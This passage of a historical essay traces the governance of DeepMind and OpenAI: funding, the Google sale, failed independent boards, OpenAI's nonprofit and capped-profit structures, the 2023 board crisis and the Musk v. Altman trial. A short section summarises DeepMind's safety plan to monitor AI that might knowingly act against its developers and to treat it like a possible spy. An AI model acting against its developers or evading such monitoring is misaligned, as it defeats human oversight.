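In December 2011 he added a forecast that was easier to test, predicting that within eight years there would be an "impressive proto-AGI" that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language. None had appeared by then. Readers later pointed to Gato, a 2022 DeepMind system that could caption pictures, play video games and control a robot arm. If Gato counts, his forecast was about right on the substance but three years early, which is a better record than most AI forecasters had at the time.

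### Why careful people should arrive first

In 2010, hardly any investors would fund AGI research. Peter Thiel, who already supported the Singularity Institute, was an exception, and DeepMind's founders reached him through Yudkowsky's circle. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel, and describes a party at Thiel's house in San Francisco. LittleSis, a database of links between powerful people, places the meeting at the Singularity Summit. Hassabis had prepared for a year. He had once been the world's second-best chess player under 14, and he knew that Thiel loved the game, so he used it to start the conversation. Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million, roughly $2.25 million.

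Fear of AI evidently helped DeepMind raise money. An institute that wanted to make AI safe before anybody built it had helped to finance the company, which meant to build it. Later investors included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype whose fund ended up with about 1 per cent of the company, and Elon Musk, who invested after Hassabis pointed out that a hostile superintelligence could follow Musk's colonists to Mars.

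Suleyman saw no contradiction in this. He expected huge benefits from the technology and wanted to reduce its dangers, but he did not think that required anyone to pause. According to Metz and colleagues, the founders believed they were uniquely placed to protect the world because they understood the risks.

According to *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, Hassabis wasn't part of the Singularity crowd, but he shared its assumption that AI would be safest as a "singleton", a single project with no rivals. He imagined gathering the best scientists at a secluded research centre, something like the Manhattan Project, to create a safe superintelligence.

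This plan addresses the fear of a race, because a project without rivals can take as long as it needs. But the careful project must also keep a lead at least as long as the safety work takes. If it is two years ahead and the work takes three, it has to choose between releasing something unsafe and being overtaken. It must also stay careful when caution costs it money. And everyone else who can build AGI has to join the project or stay out of the field, which its founders can't bring about by being careful. They can easily draw rivals in, since every success is further evidence that AGI can be built.

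A singleton also makes control by a few people more likely, so a founder who wanted a singleton and took that danger seriously would need someone outside the project who could overrule it.

### The conditions of sale

Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would remain independent, because he thought that was the best way to stop its technology becoming dangerous, but he gave up on independence within about four years. Late in 2012, the neural-network researcher Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students auctioned their services. DeepMind entered the auction but soon dropped out, and Google won at $44 million, about twenty times what Thiel had first invested in DeepMind. Thiel stopped investing around then because he found DeepMind too expensive and too mainstream, and Hassabis decided that he had to sell the company.

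DeepMind's founders set two conditions for selling the company: nobody could use its technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists would oversee any AGI. Google offered $650 million. Facebook offered the founders more but rejected the conditions, and Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

The founders had reasons besides safety to prefer Google, so even if they gave up money for safety, as this account says, that is weaker evidence that they meant what they said. Hassabis had talked to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, and thought Zuckerberg didn't see why AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Google could also supply the computing power that DeepMind needed, which was Hassabis's main reason according to Mallaby's book. The conditions probably mattered to him, but the choice of buyer doesn't show how much money he would have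 given up for them.

The conditions were also hard to enforce. Google bought the whole company, so the founders no longer owned any of it and earlier investors such as Musk had no further say. If Google broke its word, the founders could complain or resign. The outside board was important because, with real authority, it would have given them a third option.

### One meeting at SpaceX

The board met on 14 August 2015 in a conference room beside Musk's office at SpaceX, his rocket company, and never met again. Musk was a member, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, also attended.

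Before the end of the year, Musk and Hoffman were both backing OpenAI, a new laboratory that competed with DeepMind. Hassabis was furious. According to Mallaby, the two men had listened to DeepMind's plans as guests and then used what they heard "to double-cross him". OpenAI's creation also ended the hope, among those who held it, that a single project would build AGI.

Even with more loyal members, the board would have risked helping a rival. In 2015 very few people both understood AGI and took it seriously, and they were the most likely to want a laboratory of their own. They could not supervise DeepMind without knowing its plans, which would be valuable to a competitor. People with no interest in AI would have been safer to confide in, but less able to tell whether the plans were dangerous.

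### Project Mario

Between 2016 and 2019, DeepMind's founders negotiated with Google for a stronger arrangement, under the code name Project Mario. Google had reorganised in 2015 under a holding company, Alphabet, whose other businesses ran more or less separately, so a separate DeepMind no longer seemed outlandish. Mallaby describes these negotiations in his book, and the magazine *Colossus* printed an extract.

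One proposal was a nine-seat governing board, with three seats each for DeepMind, Alphabet and independent members. If the two companies disagreed, either would need at least two of the independents to reach a majority of five. Such a board would have had much more power than an advisory panel. But Alphabet would have been paying for DeepMind's research while risking being outvoted on what happened to that research, perhaps just when it became valuable. Alphabet never put such a board in place.

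The founders also prepared to leave, with an exit plan that called for $5 billion. Hoffman, despite the events of 2015, pledged $1 billion of his own, which left $4 billion to find. According to DeepMind's accounts, it lost £477 million in 2019, and Alphabet forgave it £1.1 billion of debt. At that rate of loss, $5 billion would have lasted about eight years, but the cost of AI research was growing quickly. DeepMind would also have needed somebody else's computers, and Alphabet owned its technology, so the founders could hardly have taken the company with them if they had carried out a threat to leave.

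Another proposal would have turned DeepMind into a company limited by guarantee, a British legal form that charities often use. Such a company has members instead of shareholders, so nobody can buy it. Of the proposals, this one best addressed the fear that a single corporation would own AGI. It also required the largest concession from Alphabet, which would have had to give up ownership of a business it had bought for $650 million and supported ever since.

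Every version needed Alphabet's consent, and DeepMind's founders had little to offer in return. Mallaby documents considerable tension around 2017 between Hassabis and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who was more concerned with the near future. Google's founders better understood what AI might become but were no longer closely involved in the company. Suleyman, who had pressed hardest for a safety board, went on leave in 2019 and then moved to Google. In December 2019 Pichai also became Alphabet's chief executive.

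The talks formally ended in 2021. In May of that year, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google had called them off and that Hassabis had told his staff in April. Senior Google executives would make up most of the ethics board that reviewed DeepMind's work.

A reviewer of Mallaby's book thinks OpenAI and Anthropic have since shown that an independent company could raise enough money, though with difficulty. But by the end of 2023 OpenAI had taken billions of dollars from Microsoft, and Anthropic had accepted large investments from Amazon and Google. If DeepMind had left Google, it might well have had to negotiate with another technology company on similar terms.

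### "This is wartime"

AI companies were fairly cautious about releasing new models until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Mallaby concludes that once consumers had taken to ChatGPT, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". Five months later, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime".

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and put Hassabis in charge of both. In a note to staff, published by Google DeepMind (2023), he announced a Scientific Board to oversee the research, led by Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's earliest researchers. Five insiders, including Hassabis and Legg, would choose its members from the merged teams. Its purpose was to direct research, not to guard against catastrophe, so the board that had met at SpaceX still had no replacement.

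The merger changed the laboratory's purpose. Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, writes that DeepMind had worked for years without pressure to earn money for Google but is now central to Google's main products. Hassabis told him that commercial pressure had made companies share less of their research, which he called "a shame" but understandable.

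### The condition about weapons

The ban on military use outlasted the board, partly because Google made a similar promise in 2018, after its employees protested against a Pentagon contract called Project Maven. Google pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed the pledge in February 2025. Hassabis had made a ban on military use a condition of selling his company, but he co-wrote the blog post that accompanied the change. The post argued that democracies should lead in AI amid growing global competition.

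In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use Google DeepMind's Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. Many military uses are lawful, so the agreement is hard to reconcile with the 2014 condition as Metz and colleagues describe it. Someone could defend the change by arguing that a democratic government might need advanced AI because hostile governments will have it. That is an argument for abandoning the condition, and it is also a common argument for joining a race.

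More than 580 Google employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider, according to Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at DeepMind, called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words". In May a group in the London office began the first formal campaign for a union at any leading AI laboratory, seeking some of the influence that the founders had failed to secure by contract. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through a British conciliation service instead.

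### What the fear did secure

DeepMind's safety research has lasted much better than its governance. Legg led the technical AGI safety team. He also talked to job applicants about how soon AGI might come and what could go wrong, partly to see how they reacted, since many people found the subject "completely bonkers". Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, said her conversations with him made her worry about her children's future. By 2023, about 600 people, a quarter of the staff, belonged to an internal AGI discussion group he had started.

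Legg was fairly optimistic about alignment. He told TIME there was a 70 per cent chance that he and others would solve the problem by 2028, and he thought pessimists had ignored progress on difficulties such as getting a machine to understand human values. He also gave human-level AI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by then. Assuming for simplicity that the two are independent, even his optimistic forecast implies a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI will exist in 2028 without a solution to alignment.

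The team's fullest statement of its plans is *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, an April 2025 paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues, including Legg. They thought very capable AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, and concentrated on two dangers: people who misuse AI on purpose, and AI that knowingly acts against its developers' wishes.

DeepMind's researchers propose to prevent misuse through tight security, limits on who can use dangerous abilities, and monitoring. They propose two defences against misalignment. The first is to train the system well, which becomes difficult once people can no longer judge its work unaided. They would therefore use AI to help with the judging, for example by having one copy of a system look for flaws in another copy's answer. The second is to assume that the training has failed. The developer would then treat its own AI like an employee who might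 be a spy, limiting what it can reach and watching what it does.

Much of this depends on AI improving without sudden jumps, so that methods tested on today's systems still work on slightly better ones. Yudkowsky expects those methods to fail once a system can defeat its operators. This is the old disagreement between Legg and the Singularity Institute, but Legg's side can now run experiments on real systems.

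It is harder to say how much of this work exists because the founders were afraid. Google Brain had safety researchers before the merger, so Google would probably have had some safety programme without DeepMind. But a co-founder who called AGI his "number 1 risk for this century" surely made the programme larger and started it earlier, and recruits who cared about the problem had a reason to join DeepMind. Allan Dafoe, who had started the Future of Humanity Institute's governance programme, joined and is another of the paper's co-authors.

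The programme gives its researchers knowledge and some influence, but no power to refuse. Alexander Turner, also a co-author of the 2025 paper, spent months arguing inside the company against the Pentagon deal and tried to persuade Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. He failed and resigned in June 2026. The deal isn't a matter of alignment, and Google might listen more closely to a warning that a model was about to escape control. But the founders had wanted a board so that nobody would have to rely on the owner's willingness to listen. On that point, the people who say the founders' fear produced only promises are right. The safety programme is more than a promise, but Google can shrink, ignore or close it at any time.

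### The change of leadership in August 2026

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis gave up running Google DeepMind. He became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and remained head of Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company. Kavukcuoglu took over as a senior vice-president reporting to Pichai, and nobody took the title of chief executive.

In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis gave staff a hopeful account of the change. Hassabis wrote that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted time to help the world get the next steps right. Pichai wrote that he and Hassabis had long discussed such a role, and that Google had to "accelerate all this work".

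Other explanations were less hopeful. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* connects the change to Google's struggle to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic. Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late, and several leading researchers had left for competitors. Three engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to California and that DeepMind was losing some of its remaining independence. One said Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. Google disputed this and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and its freedom in research.

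Both accounts could be true, since a company may gladly give a founder the time he asks for when it also wants someone else to run his laboratory. The change affects oversight less than it appears to, because DeepMind had lost its chance of legal independence five years earlier and its remaining independence rested mostly on Hassabis's personal standing. He can still advise, but a manager who answers directly to Pichai is now responsible for the models.

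### From a private board to a public one

Hassabis said repeatedly in 2026 that AI was moving too fast. In January he told Albergotti that shortages of memory chips were slowing progress and that this "may be a good thing". In May he said that the public was right to worry and that the next decade left humanity "little margin for error", according to The Stanford Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at “species-level transition”* (2026). In September he supported a call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for AI companies to improve their models more slowly.

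This is consistent with his having led one of the fastest competitors for most of that time, since someone in a race can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do it alone. A company that has fallen behind might also want a slowdown, and Google had fallen behind by the summer. But his worry is much older than Google's difficulties, so they can't be the whole explanation.

Hassabis now wants public oversight of the kind he failed to get from Google. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI government oversight* outlines the proposal he published in July. The United States would create a standards body, and developers would share each new model with it 30 days before launch. If the body found serious risks, the leading laboratories could slow down together. Infobae's *Google pide un marco regulatorio global para prevenir desastres* (2026) adds that the body would decide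 which models count as frontier and would coordinate tests with federal agencies and national laboratories. Developers of frontier models would have to improve their cybersecurity, vet key staff and set aside resources for safety research.

A body like this could avoid two of the problems that defeated the earlier plans. It would cover every leading American developer, so none would fall behind by accepting oversight. And if it had the force of law, no parent company could shut it down. Hassabis would accept either a body under federal supervision or an industry self-regulator like the one for American stockbrokers, but self-regulation would again leave the overseers dependent on the companies they oversee. A joint slowdown also requires competitors to agree on how fast to develop their products. Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*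 notes that nobody yet knows whether antitrust enforcers would allow this.

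## OpenAI: building a rival so that no one company controls AGI

When Elon Musk hosted DeepMind's oversight board in August 2015, he had already agreed to help Sam Altman set up a competitor. Altman ran Y Combinator (YC), a firm that funds and advises start-ups. Their laboratory, OpenAI, opened that December. Both men had said publicly that AI might be catastrophic. Musk had compared building it to "summoning the demon", and in February 2015 Altman had written that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. But in their emails they wrote more about the danger that Google would control AI.

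The emails are public because Musk later sued. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the messages disclosed in court and those that OpenAI published in its own defence. The collection is good evidence of what the founders told one another, but it is incomplete, because they settled some things by phone and each side had an interest in releasing whatever helped its case.

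### Altman's argument of May 2015

On 25 May 2015 Altman told Musk he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that YC start a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the staff would be paid like people at a successful start-up. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

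The conclusion of Altman's short message depends on premises he did not state. He began with the claim that nobody can stop AI. That may be true, but a rival to Google could still make AI arrive sooner. Suppose Google alone would have built AGI in 2045, and competition brings the date forward to 2035. The world would then have ten fewer years for safety research. Altman gave no reason to think that a new laboratory would leave the date unchanged.

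He also assumed that Google would be a bad owner. Musk gave a reason the following February, when he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The description of DeepMind's philosophy had some basis, since Hassabis did hope that a single project would build AGI. But Hassabis was also trying to put outsiders in a position to restrain Google, and Musk knew this because he was one of them.

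The argument also requires the newcomers to behave better than Google, to keep doing so once they have something immensely valuable, and to win or at least come close. In February 2016 Musk guessed that DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10 per cent within two or three years. If he was right, OpenAI, then two months old, had very little time to catch up. Most of its later changes came from trying to win or come close. That cost far more than anyone had expected, and the money made it harder to keep behaving better than Google.

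### A nonprofit to hold the technology

Altman sent Musk a fuller plan in June. The laboratory would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", because he thought the safest future was one in which many people held the power. Safety would be "a first-class requirement". In November he added that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

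OpenAI was set up as a nonprofit mainly out of fear that a few people would control AGI. A nonprofit has no shareholders who could own AGI or demand that it make them rich. Altman also wanted to separate the researchers' pay from their results by giving them shares in YC's start-ups, so that an engineer would gain nothing by rushing out a dangerous system. This was a sensible idea, but Musk thought it made people's incentives less clear. In an email, he also suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it. OpenAI later published the email to show that he had doubted the nonprofit structure from the start.

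Altman proposed that the foundation use the technology "for the good of the world", and that five people decide whenever it wasn't obvious what that meant. He named himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied, "Agree on all". The plan would have kept any one company from controlling AGI, but it would have given the hardest decisions to five men from the technology business whom nobody outside had chosen. OpenAI did not adopt that board, but the question of who would oversee the people controlling AGI came up again within two years.

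Altman and Greg Brockman, who would run the laboratory day to day, planned to raise $100 million. Musk thought this would sound hopeless compared with the budgets of Google and Facebook. He told them to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors didn't. According to OpenAI, the nonprofit eventually raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors.

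On the morning of the launch, 11 December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to offer OpenAI's recruits far more money not to join. The next day OpenAI raised each founding researcher's salary by $100,000. The two labs were competing for staff before OpenAI had done any research.

### Why openness seemed safe

OpenAI said publicly that it would encourage its researchers to publish their work and would share any patents. In March 2016, Brockman explained the reasoning in draft answers for a *Wired* fact-checker. He wrote that if many people have AI systems of about the same ability, they can keep any one bad actor in check. He added that OpenAI didn't claim to have all the answers.

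Spreading access to AGI works as a safeguard if no system can pull far ahead of the rest and if defence is about as easy as attack. If one attacker can do damage that all the defenders together can't prevent, wider access makes things worse. Suppose 200 groups each have a system capable of such damage, and each group has a 1 per cent chance of misusing it. The chance that at least one does is about 87 per cent.

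Somebody whose name the court redacted made a similar objection to Musk on 2 January 2016, three weeks after the launch. The writer warned that openness would not solve the safety problem and might increase the danger, and pointed him to *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. Musk forwarded the message, and Ilya Sutskever, the neural-network researcher leading OpenAI's scientific work, answered within the hour. He fairly summarised the worry that, if AI improves very suddenly and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a great deal of hardware to build the unsafe one.

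Sutskever didn't dispute this. He expected that OpenAI would need to "start being less open" as its work advanced. He said the name meant that people would share in the benefits of finished AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". In the meantime, he thought sharing everything was the right strategy "for recruitment purposes". Musk agreed, replying "Yup".

The founders did not entirely hide this view. Brockman's draft answers for *Wired* also allowed that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. But the founders seem to have said nothing publicly about recruitment, and anyone who joined or gave money because of the name could reasonably have expected openness to be a lasting principle.

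Nick Bostrom's paper on openness set out the deeper difficulty. Openness makes it less likely that one group will monopolise AI, but it also shortens the leader's lead, and a developer whose rivals are only weeks behind can't afford to stop and check for danger. OpenAI's remedy for control by a few therefore made a race worse. (Bostrom was much more favourable to sharing safety techniques, which help whoever is in front.)

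In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Tesla, made a more practical objection. He argued that Google could immediately copy any published advance and apply it with far more computing power. If OpenAI kept publishing but couldn't seriously compete, it might be helping Google "for free", the opposite of what its founders wanted.

Yudkowsky objected to another competitor, open or not. In 2021 he wrote that OpenAI's launch had badly damaged humanity's chances of survival. He thought the people who took the danger seriously had been starting to cooperate, and that Musk had destroyed this by making the question who should own AI. Hassabis's anger and the competition over salaries support his view that trust was lost. It is less clear how much cooperation there was to lose, since DeepMind already belonged to Google, which wanted to sell AI and had other commercial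 rivals.

### The founders as possible dictators

In 2017 Sutskever concluded that progress depended above all on the size of experiments. That July he told Musk that OpenAI needed to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, and to increase its hardware spending exponentially every year. He thought AGI would ultimately take less than $10 billion of hardware. He wrote that with enough funding, OpenAI had a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". Vinge had also thought that people could still set those conditions.

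Nobody expected to raise that much in donations. Musk, Brockman and Sutskever agreed that a nonprofit had been the right structure at the beginning but might no longer be. Brockman sketched a plan in which the nonprofit would become a company in 2018 and eventually a government project. They then had to settle who would control the company.

Musk wanted between 50 and 60 per cent of the shares. He would have the right to appoint four directors, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have three seats between them. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to twelve or sixteen people and his share of the votes fell to about a quarter.

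Musk's rules could have prevented that change. A new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two of Musk's four appointees could have blocked any new director. He may have meant to give up control, but he would have decided when to do so.

Brockman and Sutskever nearly accepted. In August they had told Shivon Zilis, a Musk associate who advised OpenAI, that they could tolerate Musk having almost full control for two or three years. Their one fixed condition was an "ironclad agreement" that nobody would have absolute control of AGI if OpenAI created it. On 20 September they told Musk and Altman in an email titled "Honest Thoughts" that they had been careless about this.

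They reminded Musk that he feared Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship", and said that they feared it too. They therefore thought it was a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose, especially when other structures were possible. Musk had said he didn't want to control the final AGI, but they had seen during the negotiation that control mattered to him a great deal. They also told Altman that they didn't understand why he wanted to be chief executive so badly, and asked him whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it was connected to his political goals.

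They also criticised themselves for not pressing Musk about control, because they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. This admission is some of the best evidence about the founders' motives, because it was embarrassing and they had no obvious reason to make it up. It shows that fear and money both influenced the same two people in the same month, and that money had more influence until they noticed.

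Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* recounts that he told Zilis he had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever. Altman said the plan for a company had annoyed Holden Karnofsky, the former critic of the Singularity Institute, who was by then on OpenAI's board and whose foundation had given OpenAI $30 million.

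Their argument applies to every project that builds AGI to keep it from a potential dictator, because the people building it have to trust one another with it. These four had known one another for about two years and already couldn't trust one another that far.

### Musk leaves

For a few months, the founders looked for money that would not give anyone control. Altman considered selling a new cryptocurrency, but the safety team worried about what it might lead to, and Musk thought it would ruin OpenAI's credibility. At the end of January 2018, Musk wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Karpathy estimated that DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, excluding computing costs. That was nearly twice the total donations OpenAI's nonprofit would raise in its whole history.

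Karpathy suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which could fund the research by selling self-driving cars. Musk told Brockman and Sutskever that this was the only path that could "even hope to hold a candle to Google". It would also have put the laboratory inside a company that Musk ran and whose directors owed their duty to its shareholders. Brockman and Sutskever didn't take up the idea, and Musk left OpenAI's board in February. That December he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant beside DeepMind and Google at "0%. Not 1%" unless something changed dramatically.

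Musk's forecast was badly wrong, though he was right that OpenAI would need billions of dollars a year. His proposal also suggests that he had become less worried about concentrated control if he was the one who would have it.

### The promise to stop competing

In an email to Musk that January, Brockman called the moral high ground OpenAI's "biggest tool". To keep it, he argued, OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit and put more effort into safety. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote. The Charter that OpenAI published in April 2018 committed it to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. In the draft that Altman sent Musk, a typical trigger was a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

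No other leading laboratory had made a promise like this. It addressed the race directly, because a developer that stops competing takes pressure off the leader. But OpenAI alone would judge whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to success. Competitors usually doubt one another's caution, and OpenAI's founders had started it because they distrusted the leading project. The Charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, which made it less likely that a rival would get far enough ahead to need its help.

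OpenAI has never announced that a rival met the test. It came closest to a merger in November 2023, during the crisis over Altman's dismissal, when its directors reportedly approached Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, but Anthropic declined.

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and said that the model probably marked the beginning of AGI. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) takes its title from Brockman's closing words at a press briefing. It also quotes the Charter's definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The 2018 draft had said "creative work". If OpenAI was right, it had reached AGI first, so there was no rival ahead of it to stop competing with.

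### GPT-2 and the end of openness

Sutskever's prediction that OpenAI would become less open came true in February 2019, when it withheld the full version of GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs on almost any subject. OpenAI's researchers feared that people would use the model to mass-produce spam and fake news, so at first they published only a small version. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

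Many researchers thought the caution was a publicity stunt, or complained that they couldn't check the claims. The model turned out to be fairly harmless, but nobody could be sure of that in February, and little was lost by waiting nine months to find out. The delay also gave developers some practice in withholding a model before they had a dangerous one.

OpenAI sold access to its next model, GPT-3, and did not publish it. In early 2019 OpenAI had no product to protect, but now secrecy also protected a source of income, so it is hard to tell how much of its later secrecy came from fear. In August 2025 it again published language models that anyone could download, releasing two that were weaker than its best.

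### A cap on profit

In March 2019 Altman sent Musk a draft announcement of a new company, OpenAI LP. According to the draft, OpenAI would need "many billions of dollars", had not been able to raise that much as a nonprofit, and feared that becoming an ordinary company would mean giving up its mission. The new company would therefore let investors and employees make a profit, but only up to a limit. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would belong to the nonprofit. A year earlier, Altman had been considering a limit of 50 times.

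Most start-ups would never reach a cap of a hundredfold return. OpenAI meant it for the case in which it built AGI and became richer than any company in history. Any returns above the cap would then go to the public. The nonprofit's board also kept control of the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Altman later told Musk that the board could cancel all the equity if safety required it.

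On paper this arrangement was strong, and much better than anything DeepMind's founders got from Google. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and had committed many times that by early 2023.

### The board uses its powers

On 17 November 2023 four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave the public no details. Sutskever was one of the four. Another, Helen Toner, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. A law firm that investigated for the next board concluded that the directors had dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety.

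The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but Microsoft offered to hire him and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned, and Sutskever, who regretted his vote, signed their letter. Many employees were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

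In 2017 Musk had told Brockman and Sutskever that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, because they thought a company on track to AGI would matter far more than any individual. In 2023 nearly all the employees used that power together and defeated a board with full legal authority. The board could dismiss the chief executive, but it would have had little left to govern if the staff and the computers had both gone to Microsoft. The directors might have done better if they had explained their decision, since employees had little reason to give up their jobs and shares over a charge that nobody would describe.

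### A fifth of the computers

That July, Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment research, had announced a "superalignment" team to work out within four years how to control AI much more intelligent than people. They planned to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one, check that it was safe, and have many copies of it do the rest of the work. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then. In 2018 Brockman had told Musk that OpenAI was on course to solve safety, at least in outline, within three years.

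The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed. *Fortune* later reported that the team never received its promised share of computing power.

OpenAI continued its alignment research after the team was disbanded. But computing power is an AI company's scarcest resource, and any processor the team was using was unavailable for training or running products. It was almost impossible for outsiders to check whether OpenAI kept its promise of 20 per cent of computing power, and the people inside the company who could easily check had no way to enforce it except to resign.

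### The cap comes off

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to become a more ordinary company that the nonprofit would no longer control. After objections from former employees, Musk and others, and talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. The restructuring took effect that October. The company became OpenAI Group PBC (SiliconANGLE, *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial*, 2026). A PBC, or public benefit corporation, can make unlimited profits, but its directors must weigh those profits against a stated public purpose.

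The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its claim to everything above the cap and received about 26 per cent of the shares. Microsoft held about 27 per cent. Whether this was a good exchange for the public depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose that under the old rules investors and employees could have received at most C in total, and that the company ends up worth V. The nonprofit would have received V − C, and now receives 0.26 × V. The old arrangement pays it more when

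V > C ÷ 0.74,

or about 1.35 times C. If C were $1 trillion and OpenAI ended up worth $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have had $4 trillion under the cap and would get $1.3 trillion from its shares. If OpenAI ended up worth less than $1 trillion, the cap would have given it nothing.

So the Foundation is better off unless OpenAI succeeds on an enormous scale, the case the founders designed the cap for. OpenAI removed the cap just as that case was becoming plausible. In October 2022 Musk had complained to Altman that OpenAI's $20 billion valuation was "a bait and switch". By November 2026 OpenAI was raising money at a valuation more than sixty times that.

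The nonprofit's control of OpenAI survived the restructuring better than the cap on investors' returns did. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them, and under the agreements with the attorneys general its safety committee can block a model's release. The directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide questions of safety. These terms are stronger than an ethics board's advice, and state officials can enforce them. However, nearly the same people sat on both boards when the restructuring took effect, and the events of 2023 suggest that a board willing to act would also need the staff's support.

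### *Musk v. Altman*

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of manipulating him into giving $38 million to a charity and then turning it into a business that made other people rich. The trial opened in Oakland, California, in April 2026 and lasted three weeks.

The exhibits added detail about the founders' motives but didn't change the picture much. In November 2015 Musk wanted an independent nonprofit devoted to "the positive advent of strong AI distributed widely to humanity", though it might still earn more than it spent. In an exchange about a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, he said that governance was critical because he didn't want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. These messages support his claim that the charitable purpose mattered to him. OpenAI's lawyers could answer with his 2017 messages, in which he agreed that the nonprofit might no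 longer be useful and asked for most of the shares.

Brockman's private journal was awkward for OpenAI because in 2017 he had asked himself in it what would get him to a billion dollars, and had written that it would be wrong to take the nonprofit away from Musk. These remarks fit what he and Sutskever admitted in "Honest Thoughts". His fear of an AGI dictatorship still appears sincere, since he risked losing both Musk's money and the company by raising it.

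The court never decided whether anyone had betrayed OpenAI's mission. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), the nine jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form, which was whether Musk had sued in time. On 18 May they took less than two hours to find that he had not. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and dismissed his claims. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* (2026), if he had sued in time, the jurors and then the judge would have had to decide whether the founders misused his donations and broke their promises to him to enrich themselves.

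Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The Daily Record's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) notes that the judge thought an appeal might be difficult, because when the time limit ran out is a question of fact and she saw substantial evidence for the jury's answer. Bloomberg Law described the case as heading to appeal with its core claims untested. The verdict therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI kept its promises.

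### Two pauses and a cancelled model

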